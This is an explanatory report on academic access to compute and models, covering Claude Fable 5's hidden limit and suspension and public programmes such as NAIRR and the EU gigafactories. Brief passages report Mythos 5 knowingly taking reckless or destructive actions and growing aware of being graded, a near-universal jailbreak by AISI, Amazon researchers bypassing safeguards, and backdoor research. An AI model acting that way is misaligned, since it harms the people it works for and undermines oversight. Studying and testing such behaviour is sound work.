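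Researchers can apply for time on national machines through programmes such as NAIRR, but the rules do not always suit AI research, where finding out how well a method works is itself a result. *Blueprint for an AI-Enabled Particle Theory Community* (2026) criticises the usual rules for treating most AI experiments as wasted compute because they may produce no new physics.

### Whether more compute brings more influence

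If compute were the main obstacle, researchers with more of it should produce more influential work. Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* for foundation models, large models such as GPT and Llama that people adapt to many tasks. They identified 5,889 papers on foundation models among 34,828 accepted at eight leading conferences between 2022 and 2024. They used a language model to find the hardware described in each paper. They also collected 613 papers rejected by or withdrawn from one conference, ICLR. Only about one paper in six gave the number of GPUs, so they also surveyed 229 lead authors.

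The median accepted paper used four GPUs. Papers that used more computing power tended to get more citations, and the link was stronger for total computing speed than for the number of GPUs. Accepted ICLR papers used more compute on average than rejected ones, but the two distributions were very similar. No other conference in the study published its rejections, so the evidence that compute helps a paper get accepted is thin. Of 140 authors whose papers gave a GPU count, 46% said they had used more GPUs than the paper reported, often for experiments that they left out.

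Chen and colleagues examined 13,921 papers from three NLP conferences between 2020 and 2025. They measured a paper's computing power by the peak speed of the largest set of GPUs it described. They ranked 2,194 papers from 2020 to 2023 that gave full details by citations, comparing each with others from the same year on the same topic. They also adjusted for the conference, team size and number of institutions.

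The 20% of papers that used the most computing power accounted for 84% to 90% of the total each year, but only 27% to 32% of the citations. Papers that used ten times as much computing power ranked 3.5 percentage points higher on average. Computing power explained less than 0.5% of the variation in rank beyond what the other factors explained. With a different adjustment for field, the effect was smaller and could have been due to chance.

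These findings are compatible with those of Hao and colleagues, because a factor can raise the average while predicting little about any one paper. In the NLP study, 14.5% of the papers that used the most computing power were among the most cited tenth, compared with 9.1% of the others. The high-compute papers were therefore 59% more likely to reach the top tenth, but more than 85% of them did not.

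The results also depend on how each study counts citations. A few famous papers receive a very large number, which raises an average but hardly affects a ranking. Hao and colleagues used average citation counts. When Chen and colleagues used raw counts too, ten times the computing power was associated with 61% more citations.

Neither study shows that compute causes influence, since well-equipped universities may also have better-known researchers. Both leave out research that nobody could afford to do. Only 13% of the foundation-model papers were about pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, and those papers used significantly more GPUs than the rest.

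Khandelwal and colleagues give an example of how such gaps can slow research. When OpenAI's image model CLIP performed very well in 2021, researchers gave much of the credit to its training objective. By their count, it took three years for controlled experiments to show that the objective deserved less. If more groups had been able to run such experiments, researchers might have found this out sooner.

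### Engineers and time

In an older survey of more than 500 AI researchers, *Resource Democratization* found more concern about shortages of talent and data than of compute, with few differences between universities and companies. A related report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown, found that people who already used a lot of compute worried most about getting enough. Models have grown much larger since then, so more researchers may now share that worry.

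Good engineers can partly make up for a lack of chips. Khandelwal and colleagues estimated that training Pythia-1B, an open model with a billion parameters, on four A100 GPUs would take 41 days with ordinary software settings. They tried many combinations of settings, such as ways of dividing the model among the chips, and cut the estimate to 18 days, a larger reduction than doubling the number of GPUs would have achieved. *AI+MPS* suggests that universities hire research software engineers to help scientists improve their programs.

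Researchers also need time to apply for money and machines. The US National Science Foundation funded 19% of applications in the 2025 financial year, down from 26% the year before, according to Allen and Taufer. In March 2026 the US Department of Energy offered $293 million for AI in science, with the first deadline about six weeks away. A deadline that short favours universities that already have teams and administrators. If public compute requires a long application, it could therefore go mostly to the universities that need it least.

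### What each kind of safety research needs

For safety research, the main obstacle depends on the question:

| Kind of work | Access needed | Compute needed | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing ordinary behaviour | Permission to send requests | Supplied by the developer | Usage fees |
| Testing dangerous skills | A version without safeguards | Supplied by the developer | The developer's consent |
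| Interpretability | Weights | One to about 16 H100s | Secret weights |
| Studying how behaviour develops | Copies saved during training | Similar to interpretability | Few developers publish them |
| Changing the training and comparing results | Data and code | From a few GPUs to a large cluster | Compute |

**Evaluations.** To test a closed model, a researcher sends it requests and scores the answers. The developer runs the model and charges for it. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives a price of $8 per million tokens that the model reads and $40 per million that it writes. A test with 1,000 tasks, each involving 100,000 tokens of reading and 20,000 of writing, would cost:

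1,000 × (0.1 × $8 + 0.02 × $40) = $1,600

Most research groups could afford that, although long tasks for AI agents can cost far more.

Ordinary access to a model is not enough to test its dangerous skills. When Fable 5's safeguards detected a request about hacking, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that Fable 5 therefore performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on hacking tests. An outsider with an ordinary account would have learned little about what the underlying model could do.

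Anthropic gives selected outside evaluators special versions of its models, including some without the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. Its testers for this model included METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI, and Britain's AISI. But Anthropic ran most of the tests itself and chose who else took part. Outside testers can find weaknesses that others miss. In a short first round of testing, AISI made progress towards a universal jailbreak, a way past the model's safeguards on a wide range of harmful tasks. According to Anthropic, members of the public who were offered a reward for finding one had spent more than 1,000 hours trying without success.

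Interpretability research tries to explain what happens inside a model as it works, so it requires the model's weights. Anthropic studied the internals of Mythos 5, which has the same weights as Fable 5, and concluded that the model was aware it was crossing a line when it took reckless or destructive actions to complete a task. Outsiders without the weights cannot check this finding, however many chips they have.

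They can study open-weight models, and often with modest compute. *AquiLLM* (2026) estimates that a small research group can run a model on one rented H100 for several hundred to a few thousand dollars a month. The largest models need more. Marin's largest model takes up 1,070 gigabytes, and an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory:

1,070 ÷ 80 ≈ 13.4

Holding the model would take at least 14 chips, which in practice means two machines with eight chips each. Renting both machines for a month would cost $17,500 to $35,000, at $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. A university that cannot link its machines could not run the model in this form.

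Some safety questions are about how a behaviour arises during training. For example, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 became more aware of being graded as its training went on. Outside researchers need checkpoints, copies of a model saved at intervals during training, to study such a change. To find its cause, they have to retrain the model with different data or a different method.

This is where a shortage of chips hurts most. Khandelwal and colleagues estimated that a version of Pythia with 6.9 billion parameters would take 170 days to train on four A100s. Comparing two training methods, with three runs of each to rule out chance, would take:

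6 × 170 days ≈ 2.8 years

Eight H100s could do the same work in a little over six months, for $55,000 to $111,000 at the same rental prices. Many public programmes could afford that, but the typical academic in the 2024 survey could not. But results from small models may not hold for larger ones, and repeating Marin's largest run once would take about 2.2 million H100-hours and cost $3.2 million to $6.5 million.

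### What fully open models have made possible

Fully open models let outsiders study training without paying for the original run. The Allen Institute publishes OLMo's data, code and many of its checkpoints, so researchers can find out when a skill or fault appeared and what data the model had been trained on by then. The institute's OLMoTrace tool searches the training text for passages that match a model's answer word for word. This can reveal that an apparently clever answer was copied. Outsiders usually cannot establish this with a closed model.

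Open documentation also lets people repeat the training or change it. Khandelwal and colleagues could estimate the cost of retraining Pythia because its developers had published the design and settings. For example, a safety researcher could remove all text about deception from the training data and see whether the resulting model still learned to mislead people.

This kind of openness is less common than open weights. Llama, the most used model family in the papers Hao and colleagues studied, comes without its training data.

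Fully open models are also less capable than the labs' best. A fault that appears only in a very capable model, such as skilful deception during a long task, may not exist in OLMo. Researchers can develop a test on an open model, but they still need the lab's permission to run it on a closed one.

### The hidden limit in Claude Fable 5

Outside researchers also use closed models as tools, for instance to write code for their experiments. In June 2026 they learned how easily a developer could make these tools less useful.

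When Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June, it told users in the announcement that requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities, would go to Opus 4.8, and that they would see a notice each time. Anthropic described another limit, on work towards frontier models, only in the 319-page system card.

Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes the original passage. The limit applied to tasks such as building the systems that train large models or designing AI chips. Anthropic worried about speeding up developers who might build equally dangerous models with weaker safeguards. Fable 5 would still answer these requests, but less well, and Anthropic would not tell users. To weaken the answers, Anthropic could alter the user's prompt, adjust the model's internal activity or make small changes to its parameters.

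Anthropic expected the limit to affect about 0.03% of traffic, Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, but criticism began within hours. Lambert wrote that he could no longer trust the best available model for his own work on building models. Jeremy Howard, who heads the nonprofit research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would still use its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else. Others feared that the limit would obstruct academic research, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. The stated target was much narrower than AI research as a whole, as *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* noted, but users could not tell whether a particular request had triggered the limit.

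Anthropic apologised the next day and said it would make the limit visible. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, quotes the company's explanation that a visible safeguard takes longer to build because users can probe it for weaknesses. The company said a hidden one could be narrower and affect fewer harmless requests, which let it release the model sooner. Under the new policy, Opus 4.8 would answer the affected requests and users would see a notice. The restriction remained, though Willison would have preferred Anthropic to drop it.

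A hidden limit does more damage to research than an open refusal. If a student asks Fable 5 to speed up a training program and the revised program is no faster, she cannot tell whether her idea was bad or the limit weakened the model's answer. Someone testing how well the model does AI research might also score it too low and underestimate the danger. Outsiders learned of the limit because Anthropic disclosed it, so they depended on the company's honesty as well as its permission.

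More compute would have helped researchers who were willing to run a weaker, open-weight model instead, but it would not have revealed the limit.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), this export-control order covered foreigners inside the United States, including the company's own employees. German students at American universities lost the right to use the models, as did laboratories in Berlin.

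The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Washington time. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it turned off both models for everyone. Its other models kept working. Willison (2026) ran a script that sent Fable 5 a short message about once a minute, and recorded in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* that his access ended at 9:59 that evening.

The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify software flaws. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic argues that the danger was small because weaker models, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion. The company also says that government testers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation agreed that the safeguards were very strong.

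On 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 for some American organisations, more than 100 according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available worldwide again the next day.

When the model returned, it did not behave exactly as it had before, because Anthropic had added a filter that stopped Amazon's method in more than 99% of cases but also blocked more harmless coding requests. A researcher who had begun an experiment before the suspension and finished it in July would have tested two different systems. Anthropic adjusted its safeguards again on 1 September, when it released Fable 5.1, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Such changes make results from a closed model hard to repeat even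 when nobody suspends it.

Anthropic itself chose to impose the hidden limit, but the US government ordered the suspension and could have given the same order to any American lab. Researchers could switch to another model, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but this offered only partial protection because the government also asked OpenAI to limit its newer GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to DW.

Outsiders did not have Fable 5's weights, so extra chips would not have restored their access to it. The chips would have helped researchers run open-weight models, which they could keep using from their own copies. An American public model would not necessarily have been safer from such an order, since the government would have controlled it too. Researchers in other countries would have gained more from a model their own institutions had trained and could keep running.

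Agreements with the labs could solve some of these problems more cheaply than new data centres. A lab could promise researchers advance notice of changes and keep a fixed version available until a study was finished. It could also give qualified outsiders the versions without safeguards that it now gives to testers it chooses. Such agreements would have dealt with the hidden limit and the changing filters, though they could not override an export order. After the suspension, Anthropic promised US government evaluators early access to its most capable new models, staff to work with them and a significant amount of compute, but it made no comparable promise to universities.

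## What public compute programmes have delivered

Since 2024, several governments have been trying to supply some of the chips that outside researchers lack. The American programme, NAIRR, has helped about 900 research teams and educators, mainly with existing public machines and computing time donated by companies. The European Union has a network of public supercomputers and now wants private consortia to build sites several times as large. Britain has bought machines, India subsidises rented ones, and California has passed a law to plan its own public computing system.

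### What the NAIRR pilot had to offer

The federal task force that designed NAIRR asked in January 2023 for $2.6 billion over six years. A year later, the US National Science Foundation (NSF) launched a pilot without a budget of that size, combining time on government supercomputers with gifts from companies. The pilot kept running after President Trump revoked the Biden executive order that had set it up, according to FedScoop's *Senators take another swing at bill to codify federal AI resource*.

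CSET estimated in 2024 what the pilot's first six government systems could do. At full speed they could perform 3.77 × 10¹⁸ operations a second on 16-bit numbers. CSET put this at about 5,000 H100s, which fits a slower version of the chip. At the speed of the standard version:

(3.77 × 10¹⁸) ÷ (9.89 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 3,800 H100s

Most of that capacity did not last. A single machine, Summit at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, provided 87.5% of it and was due to close in October 2024. The other five systems together were equivalent to about 480 H100s, and scientists in other fields were already using much of their time. Summit was also a poor fit for most academics, because applicants had to show that their project needed at least a fifth of the machine, or about 5,500 GPUs, when the typical academic project used four.

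CSET also calculated that the early projects received about 3.3 million hours on single chips or whole servers, enough for 3.2 × 10²⁴ operations at peak speed. This leaves out 750,000 hours that NSF had not assigned to a particular system. At a more realistic 35% utilisation, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁴ operations, less than half of what Marin used to train its 535-billion-parameter model in 2026. The pilot divided this among many projects, so none could have trained a model of that size.

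NSF has since paid for some new hardware. It gave the San Diego Supercomputer Center $5.3 million to add 34 servers with four H100s each to its Expanse machine, as Bruch (2024) reported. The money also covered storage and two years of operation. If the 136 chips never stood idle, the cost over those two years would be:

$5.3 million ÷ (136 × 17,520 hours) ≈ $2.22 per H100-hour

That is about what a cloud company would charge. But the centre still has the servers after two years, so each further year costs only electricity, repairs and staff. Running all 136 chips for two years would provide about 2.4 million H100-hours, slightly more than it would take to repeat Marin's largest run.

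Companies and nonprofits provide the rest. *Overview of NSF's Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure* (Antypas, 2025) lists 26 partners, including Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. They contribute chips, cloud credits, models, data and training. *5 Ways the NAIRR Pilot is Expanding Access to AI Research Resources* (Voltage Park, 2025) reports that one cloud firm promised a million H100-hours. This is generous by academic standards, but equals only about 114 chips running continuously for a year.

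Public machines served more projects than donated ones. By the end of March 2025, 266 projects had used government-supported resources and 172 had used resources from industry, with some projects counted in both groups. These figures don't measure how much computing each side supplied, and the largest awards depended on industry and the Department of Energy.

### Who gets time on NAIRR, and how long they wait

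NAIRR is open to researchers and educators based in the United States. Large requests require a three-page proposal. Reviewers assess these proposals monthly, considering scientific merit and whether the project needs all the compute requested. By September 2025 the pilot had added a quicker route, the start-up request. According to Texas Tech University's *Requesting Resources via the NAIRR Pilot* (2025), start-up requests need only a short project description, have a cap on computing time and get an answer within two weeks.

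Although two weeks is fast for a public grant, a student who wants to test an idea that afternoon needs access sooner. After the pilot's first year, Antypas, who directs NSF's computing office, concluded that access might need to be faster and more interactive. She also thought the largest projects might need consortia.

By April 2025 the NAIRR pilot had approved 350 of more than 600 requests, or at most 58%, and some of the rest may still have been under review. NSF funded 19% of its ordinary grant applications that year. The two rates are not strictly comparable, because computing time costs the agency less than salaries do, and many NAIRR applicants already had a grant to pay their staff.

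Researchers approved by the NAIRR Pilot do not always get the machine they asked for. If a good proposal needs more time than a system has left, the pilot moves it to another system, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. Moving between two Nvidia machines is usually easy. But the pilot also has systems with chips from Cerebras, Intel's Habana, SambaNova, Graphcore and Groq, and software written for Nvidia's chips may need a lot of work before it runs on those.

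This may help to explain the only published figure on researchers' use of the donated resources. Antypas reported that 80% of partner resources were "engaged and being utilized". This probably means that at least one project was using each of those resources, not that the chips were busy 80% of the time. If so, a fifth of the donated resources had no users while the pilot was turning applicants away or making them wait. Some of the unused resources may have been software or datasets that few people needed.

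Demand has grown. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports that the pilot had connected over 400 teams and educators with resources after 18 months, and about 900 after two and a half years. That is about 22 new users a month in the first 18 months and 42 a month in the next year. NSF's total is slightly lower, at more than 800, because it counts only research projects. The users come from all 50 states, up from 42 states in April 2025, so the programme has reached well beyond the universities that already had large clusters.

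Some of the projects were the kind that a shortage of chips would otherwise prevent. A team at the University of Washington used the pilot to study backdoors, hidden faults that make a model misbehave when it meets a particular trigger. The team found that the success of a repair depended on how the developer had first trained the model, which researchers cannot learn by sending requests to a finished product. Other groups trained models to recognise images for farming, tested compressed language models and used drones to track wildfires.

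NSF also supports the National Deep Inference Fabric, a shared system that lets researchers inspect and change the inner workings of open models with up to a trillion parameters. Universities that cannot link enough chips to hold such a model can use this system instead. It works only with models whose weights are available, so researchers cannot use it to study the inner workings of Claude or GPT.

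### The operations centre and its $35 million

The NAIRR pilot was due to expire in January 2026. NSF had already decided to replace it with a longer-lasting successor, and in September 2026 it announced a NAIRR Operations Center. The San Diego Supercomputer Center leads it with the Texas Advanced Computing Center.

Press reports disagreed about the money. Tech Brew's *A government resource for AI research will get a new operation center* (2025) said that NSF planned to spend $35 million a year for up to five years, or $175 million altogether. NSF's own call for proposals rules this out. NSF's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025) offers one award of up to $35 million for a period of up to five years. Bruch, who works for the San Diego centre, also describes the award as $35 million over five years. It therefore averages:

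$35 million ÷ 5 = $7 million a year

The centre's job is to run a single website for applications, bring the scattered resources together, train users and take over the pilot's daily work. NSF's terms forbid it to acquire or run the machines that researchers use, carry out research projects or hold competitions to select new machines, so none of the $35 million pays for chips. At the price of the Expanse servers, that sum would have bought about 900 H100s. NSF will review the centre's performance after 24 months and could renew the award for another five years.

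A small office may still be good value. Antypas found that matching partners, machines and users took intensive coordination, and an office could save researchers time working out where to apply. But the number of projects NAIRR can support still depends on other budgets and on companies' willingness to contribute. The largest of those budgets, about $457 million, is for the Leadership-Class Computing Facility in Texas, which should begin operating in the 2027 financial year and will serve NAIRR users among others.

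The new centre will also convene a forum of users, who will elect their own chair and board. This will give researchers a voice, which NAIRR has lacked, and let them complain about slow reviews or unsuitable machines. NSF and the other funders will still decide what to buy.

### Independence from the partners and from Washington

NAIRR exists partly because a few companies hold most of the compute, yet those companies are among its main donors. They can stop donating at any time. A research group that depends on a lab's credits may also hesitate to publish something that embarrasses the lab. NSF's reports show no sign that a partner has interfered with a project, and the public machines give researchers an alternative to donated compute.

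Brandi Geurkink, who heads the Coalition for Independent Technology Research, told Tech Brew that independence from government matters too. Recent grant cancellations at NSF, which runs NAIRR, support her view. The agency began cancelling large numbers of grants in April 2025, mainly because officials thought they were too concerned with diversity, and some of the cancelled projects dealt with AI, including deepfake detection, according to Government Executive's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure*. A researcher who loses a grant may keep the computing time but no longer be able to pay anyone to use it.

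NSF told FedScoop that it funds the operations centre from its normal appropriations, so the centre competes for money with everything else NSF funds. For the 2027 financial year, the White House asked Congress to cut NSF's funding by 54%, to $3.9 billion. AAU, an association of American research universities, notes that the request included substantial cuts to AI programmes, although the administration calls AI a priority.

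### The bill to make NAIRR permanent

NAIRR still has no law of its own. The CREATE AI Act would establish it permanently and require it to offer computing, datasets, training, places to test AI systems and "structured access" to AI models. Structured access could matter more to safety researchers than extra chips, if it led the labs to open their closed models to qualified outsiders. The bill's summary does not say whether any company would have to take part.

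Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Don Beyer, a Democrat, introduced the current version in March 2025. The House Science Committee approved it 29–0 on 25 June 2026, after adding a requirement that NAIRR's resources work with one another. The full House had taken no recorded action on it by early September, according to LegiScan's *CREATE AI Act of 2025* (2025). In the Senate, two Democrats and two Republicans introduced a matching bill on 29 April 2026, and AIP's *CREATE AI Act of 2026* (2026) records no further action.

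The bill has support from both parties and from industry groups, but so did earlier versions that failed to become law. If Congress does not pass it before the session ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Passing it would not guarantee funding, because Congress decides each year how much to spend. With a shrinking NSF budget, a permanent NAIRR could have less compute than the pilot.

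### The Genesis Mission

The US government has committed far more to a different programme, the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025 to speed up science with AI. It began at the Department of Energy, whose national laboratories run many of the government's largest supercomputers. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (July 2026) describes commitments from more than 15 agencies. The sum is over 140 times the award for NAIRR's operations centre, though it covers research grants, data and laboratories as well as compute.

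The agencies will use a shared platform that the Department of Energy has built to connect researchers with computing, data and AI tools. The department says companies and other partners have promised at least another $800 million. In July it announced 278 projects. By GovCon Wire's count, universities lead 168, national laboratories 87 and companies 19. Genesis has therefore benefited academics, at least those whose work fits its goals.

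The government chose the goals for Genesis. The White House listed 18 challenges, including childhood cancer, the electricity grid, new materials, quantum computers and the design of nuclear weapons components. None concerns the safety of AI models or how to verify labs' claims about them. NAIRR's aims include progress in AI interpretability, security and trust, so research on whether a model has hidden objectives would clearly fit there but under none of the Genesis challenges.

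The two programmes are only loosely connected. Nuclear Engineering International wrote that Genesis builds on NAIRR, but the White House's July announcement does not mention NAIRR. Ashley Atkins, deputy director of the San Diego centre, describes the link most clearly. She says that the operations centre is aligned with Genesis and will give researchers a path to computing and data. If that includes access to the Department of Energy's machines, NAIRR users could gain a great deal. That access could also draw NAIRR, a general research programme, towards the government's priorities, especially if Genesis had the larger budget.

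### Europe's AI factories

The EU and its member states buy supercomputers jointly through the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking. It has 19 "AI factories", where supercomputing centres offer computing time and expert help to start-ups, small companies and researchers. Another 13 "antennas" offer support in places without their own supercomputer. The help is free for small companies, according to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026). When EuroHPC chose the first seven factories in December 2024, the EU and national governments committed about €1.5 billion to them.

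The largest machine is JUPITER, at Jülich in Germany, which cost about €500 million and has roughly 24,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation. In November 2026 it was still one of the world's ten most powerful supercomputers (EuroHPC JU, *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings*, 2026). France's Alice Recoque should join it in 2027. JUPITER has about six times the capacity that CSET found in the whole NAIRR pilot at its start.

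Users apply through competitive calls. In 2025 EuroHPC promised companies an answer within days for small requests and within about two weeks for large ones. The promised times are as short as those of NAIRR's start-up route and apply to much larger amounts of computing. Actual response times may differ, however, and an approved job still has to queue behind the climate and physics simulations that share these machines.

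Researchers have used public supercomputers in Europe to train models that people can download. They trained EuroLLM, which covers all 24 official EU languages, on MareNostrum 5 in Barcelona. CLAP, a popular model for language and sound, was also developed partly on public supercomputers. These models fill gaps that American companies had left, but they are far smaller than the models European businesses rent from American labs, which is why the EU decided to build something bigger.

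### How the gigafactory money adds up

On 30 July 2026 the EU opened a tender for up to seven AI gigafactories. The EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform (2026) lists the funding for each site and the minimum number of chips, which the rules set as a multiple of the number in Europe's most powerful AI factory.

| | Smaller sites | Larger sites | All sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum number | 4 | 3 | 7 |
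| EU money per site, phase one | €100 million | €200 million | – |
| EU money per site, phase two | €400 million | €800 million | – |
| EU money in phase one | €0.4 billion | €0.6 billion | €1 billion |
| EU money in both phases | €2 billion | €3 billion | €5 billion |
| Chips in phase one | At least as many | Up to twice as many | – |
| Chips in phase two | At least 3 times as many | At least 4 times as many | – |

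Member states will match what the EU pays, and the EU hopes that private investors will add €20 billion:

€5 billion + €5 billion + €20 billion = €30 billion

The EU has committed only €1 billion of that sum, for phase one. The other €4 billion depends on its next long-term budget, which governments have not agreed. An official called the total a "best estimate", according to The Next Web's *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’* (2026). Investors who build in phase one therefore cannot be sure that public money for phase two will follow.

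Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) reports that the European Commission expects each gigafactory to need at least €4 billion to €5 billion. A smaller site could get €1 billion from the EU and member states together, or 20% to 25% of that cost. A larger one could get €2 billion, or 40% to 50% if it cost no more than the estimate. In phase one, the public share would be only 4% to 5% for a smaller site and 8% to 10% for a larger one, so investors would carry nearly all the early risk.

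The official pages give no exact number of chips. If JUPITER's 24,000 are the yardstick, the full-size sites would need at least:

smaller site: 3 × 24,000 = 72,000 chips

larger site: 4 × 24,000 = 96,000 chips

The second result is close to the 100,000 chips that The Next Web gives for each gigafactory. Seven sites would hold at least 576,000 chips, and newer chips would be considerably more powerful than the same number of JUPITER's.

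### What the public would get for it

The public bodies will not own the gigafactories. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) states that consortia will build and run the sites, and that the EU and participating governments will buy computing time and pass it on to researchers, public authorities and companies. The consortia can sell the rest.

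If the public sector's share of the computing matches its share of the cost, a smaller site would provide the equivalent of 14,000 to 18,000 chips for public purposes, and a larger one 38,000 to 48,000. The smaller site would give European governments the use of fewer chips than they already own in JUPITER, though much faster ones. The governments would also have no machine left when the contract ended.

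Buying computing time does have advantages. Chips lose value quickly, and the private owners bear that loss. A government can also pay for the computing it uses rather than for a building. The Commission argues that a guaranteed customer makes it easier to raise private capital. Open Future, a European think tank that promotes digital commons, objects that this turns public money into guaranteed demand for a predominantly commercial project, and calls the effect on Europe's sovereignty a risky bet. The objection is strongest for the smaller sites, where private investors would provide at least three quarters of the money and could expect a matching say in how the site is run.

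The chip supply also makes sovereignty harder to achieve. Consortia may buy hardware from Europe or from "likeminded" countries, and may reserve some orders for European start-ups. But the Commission has also signed letters of intent with Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm, and almost all of the chips will be American. Europe would still depend on US export policy, which cut off foreign users of Fable 5 within hours in June 2026. The US government could not disable installed chips as easily, but it could delay future deliveries.

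The Next Web reports that European electricity also costs two to three times as much as American or Chinese electricity. This will be a bigger problem for a consortium that has to compete for private customers than for a public laboratory.

### Delays and the first bids

The EU first proposed its AI gigafactories in early 2025, and the plan drew 76 early responses from possible bidders. The tender came later than partners had expected, with a deadline of 12 November 2026 for formal bids. In October the Commission extended the deadline to 3 December after receiving no bids, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). The lack of bids was only weak evidence of low interest, since three weeks remained before the original deadline and bidders for large contracts usually submit at the last moment.

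On 5 November EuroHPC extended the deadline for bids for the smaller sites to 4 February 2027, so that member states could finish their budgets and commit funds. It kept the December deadline for the larger sites. Anyone who had already drafted or submitted a bid had to enter it again. Eighteen countries, including Germany, France, Italy, Spain and Poland, have signed the agreement to buy computing time together. The Netherlands, Belgium and Austria have not signed it.

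Bidding for the larger sites has now closed. *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory* (Stan, 2026) reports that Nokia, Skeleton, the telecoms operator Telia, and the cloud firms Nscale and Verda want to link sites in Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Sweden. When they announced their plans in November, they had not yet chosen the Swedish site. Spreading one gigafactory over four countries should make it easier to find power and political support, but the links between sites would slow down any training run that used them all.

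EuroHPC planned to choose the winners in early 2027 and give them up to 18 months to begin operating. The first gigafactory could therefore open in mid-2028, more than three years after the EU proposed the idea. The smaller sites have a later deadline, so mid-2028 is optimistic for them.

### Britain, California and India

Britain's AI Research Resource is the most straightforward example of public ownership. Its main machine, Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol, cost £225 million and opened fully in July 2025 with 5,448 Nvidia chips, each about as fast as an H100. Dawn, at Cambridge, has about 1,000 Intel GPUs. Researchers and small companies can apply for free time on both.

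Funding has been unsteady. In August 2024 the new UK government shelved £1.3 billion of computing projects announced by its predecessor, including £500 million for the AI Research Resource. Five months later it promised to expand the programme at least twentyfold by 2030. Twenty times Isambard-AI would be about 109,000 H100s, roughly the size of one large gigafactory. In 2025 the government also revived the largest of the cancelled machines, a supercomputer in Edinburgh, so a university that had planned its research around the original announcement would have had to change its plans twice in a year.

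California's programme is at the earliest stage. Senate Bill 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, creates a group of academics, state officials and others to design a public cloud called CalCompute, preferably housed within the University of California. Their report is due by 1 January 2027. The law does not supply any chips, and even the planning depends on the legislature providing money. Building the cloud would need much more funding.

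India has moved faster by renting GPUs from private firms, mostly Indian, with the government paying part of the bill. Its cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with a budget of about 10,400 crore rupees ($1.25 billion) over five years, a large part of it for compute. The number of GPUs on offer rose from an initial 18,000 to 38,000 by late 2025. Users paid an average of about 65 rupees ($0.75) an hour per GPU, half or less of the usual rental price of an H100. Some of the GPUs are slower models, so the real discount is smaller.

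The mission has also concentrated compute on a few developers, which NAIRR has not done. In April 2025 it chose Sarvam AI, a start-up in Bengaluru, to build a large model for Indian languages, and gave it 4,096 H100s for six months:

4,096 × 24 hours × 182 days ≈ 17.9 million H100-hours

At 35% utilisation, that is enough for about 2.2 × 10²⁵ operations, eight times as many as Marin's largest run used. India can do this because it is willing to back a private company and its suppliers can set aside thousands of chips at once. But universities cannot use the chips reserved for Sarvam during those months.

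### Ownership, use and waiting times compared

| Programme | Owner of the machines | Size | Reliance on large firms | Results so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAIRR | Public centres, universities and donor companies | About 3,800 H100s at the start, most of them in a machine due to close in 2024 | High: donated compute and models | About 900 teams and educators |
| EU AI factories | EU, member states and public centres | 19 sites, the largest with about 24,000 chips | For chips | Free help for small firms; open models such as EuroLLM |
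| EU gigafactories | Private consortia | Up to 7 sites, with at least 72,000 or 96,000 chips each | High: investors, operators and chips | None before about mid-2028 |
| British AI Research Resource | Public, through universities | About 5,400 Nvidia and 1,000 Intel chips in 2025 | For chips | Two machines in use |
| CalCompute | Undecided, preferably the University of California | No machine in the 2025 law | Undecided | A plan due by January 2027 |
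| IndiaAI Mission | Private firms, mostly Indian | About 38,000 GPUs in late 2025 | High: suppliers and chips | Cheap rental; large awards to developers such as Sarvam |

Every programme in the table depends on the chip designers. But public ownership protects researchers from a supplier that raises its prices or withdraws a donation, and Britain and the AI factories offer the most protection of this kind. India's mission and the gigafactories rely on private owners instead, which lets governments spread the cost over several years and leave construction to others.

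The figures on use are too limited to rank the programmes. NAIRR's 80% is the share of donated resources that have users, India's 38,000 is the number of chips on offer, and the EU reports the number of sites. None of these figures measures how many hours the chips spent on research. Officials also have a reason to prefer them, since a count of projects or sites can only rise, while a measure of a machine's idle time might embarrass its buyers.

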